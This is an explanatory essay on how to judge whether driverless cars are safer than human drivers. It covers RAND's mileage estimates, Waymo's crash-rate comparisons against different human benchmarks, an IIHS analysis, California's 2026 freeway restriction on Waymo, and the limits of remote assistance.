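Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, the probability of no deaths in *n* miles would be approximately

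*e*^(−rate × *n*).

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, this probability has to fall to 5%. That happens when rate × *n* is about 3, so

*n* = 3 / rate = 3 / 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common, the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles.

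The 275 million miles apply only if nobody dies. One death raises the figure to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 580 million. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more driving. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, it would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving any improvement. The human rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.20 in 2024, so the standard will change during a test that takes decades.

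Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them. They recommended simulations, pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Their arithmetic still holds, but they assumed a fleet of 100 cars, and the largest fleet is now far larger.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas.

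| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. The biggest difference was at junctions, with 15 such crashes instead of 404. The smallest percentage reduction was in rear-end crashes, at 48%, with 88 instead of 169. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer, but Waymo does not break this figure down by age, so it is unclear whether children benefit as much as adults, whom pedestrian detectors find more easily.

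Waymo's cars have driven close to 275 million miles, but that does not yet prove that they cause or suffer fewer deaths. At the 2013 rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and the cars' record is not free of deaths. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone in another vehicle. A count of this kind includes such deaths regardless of who was to blame. When Waymo gave about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, objected to its message that it was already saving lives and estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average driver. Waymo has since grown too fast for that estimate to hold, but the company itself says it has driven too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

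### Which human drivers?

A self-driving car's crash rate means little without a human rate to compare it with, and the choice of human drivers can change the result considerably. For its comparison, Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two members of the group being measured.

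Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes, because government researchers estimate that police do not hear of 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The airbag figures have no such correction and also show an 82% advantage, which is reassuring.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers for IIHS. They took the reports that companies must send to NHTSA about automated-vehicle crashes, covering July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and read the crash descriptions. They judged that 78% of the 736 crashes were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28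 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

This is a good example of combined assessment. Three people judged which incidents counted, and the rest was simple arithmetic. At least two had to agree on each case, and they discussed any disagreements. They call the judgement subjective and warn that reading every description will become impossible as fleets grow.

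Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries. This figure is based on only 14 crashes, and it was unknown whether anyone had been hurt in another seven. If all seven had involved injuries, the reduction would have been about 72%. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, which also lowers the number of injuries, since a car driven by a person always has at least one occupant. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's car was the one in front.

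The two analyses agree well overall but use very different benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap is probably because Waymo concentrates on the dense streets where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's benchmark seems fairer, but the company's claim of a 90% reduction in San Francisco depends on it. Waymo's current rate would still be about half that of human drivers against the lower benchmark.

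Both analyses compare Waymo with all drivers, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but it does not show that the cars are better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo would like to make that comparison too, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Robotaxis are also newer than most cars, but an insurance study by Swiss Re with Waymo found that, across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers.

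Robotaxis compete mainly with professional drivers, who may be safer than average. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* made this argument and claimed that Waymo did worse than the city's taxis and hire cars on deaths and serious injuries. The researchers later retracted that analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note in Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*. Professional drivers remain a reasonable benchmark, but the retracted figures are not evidence that Waymo is more or less safe than they are.

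None of these results applies to other companies. NHTSA requires them to report crashes but not miles driven, and according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage data but cannot show how often a company's cars crash. NHTSA set up its database to find defects, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating records collected for one purpose as proof of something else.

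### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's figures cover ordinary streets only, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. Another seemed to try to pass a highway patrol "traffic break", in which police hold back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

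The DMV was responding to a repeated problem: Waymo's cars had driven into active construction zones in May, and the company had since made corrections and accepted restrictions. The order applies until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Although the order covers only California, Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company said it would keep testing on freeways with trained specialists, which means returning from driverless operation to test drivers there (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

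This was a failure of the machine, since nobody was in the driver's seat to make a mistake or take over. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well get it right, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat each other's errors. A fleet's average crash rate could therefore be far lower than that of human drivers and still hide a danger to road workers. The DMV was right not to wait for a statistically significant number of injuries.

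### Help from a distance

Waymo's cars can contact a remote adviser when they meet something unusual. The adviser supplies information about the scene, but the car still does the driving. Waymo says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry best practice.

The arrangement avoids the main weakness of the other three, because a remote adviser does not have to watch an uneventful road for hours. The car alerts the adviser only when it needs help. If it can wait safely, the difference between a two-second and a twenty-second answer matters little. One adviser can also serve many cars. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of experiments found a similar division of labour promising, with the machine doing the routine work and people handling cases that need wider knowledge.

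However, the car has to detect that it needs help. Software that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not request it. Remote advice is also too slow for emergencies. In 2023 a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. This happened within seconds, too quickly for a remote adviser to have understood the scene.

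Waiting for an answer can also cause trouble, especially if many cars need one at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some had to wait, which added to the congestion. A company that employs only enough advisers for a normal day will have too few in an emergency, when blocked roads do the most harm.

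Waymo's crash statistics describe cars with remote help, and nobody has published a comparison with the same cars working alone, so it is unclear whether the remote advisers prevent many crashes or hardly any. Federal records don't help much because they put remote advice in the same category as remote driving, where a person controls the vehicle from a distance. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to separate the two. Companies could also publish how often their cars ask for help, how long they wait for it and how often the advice is wrong.
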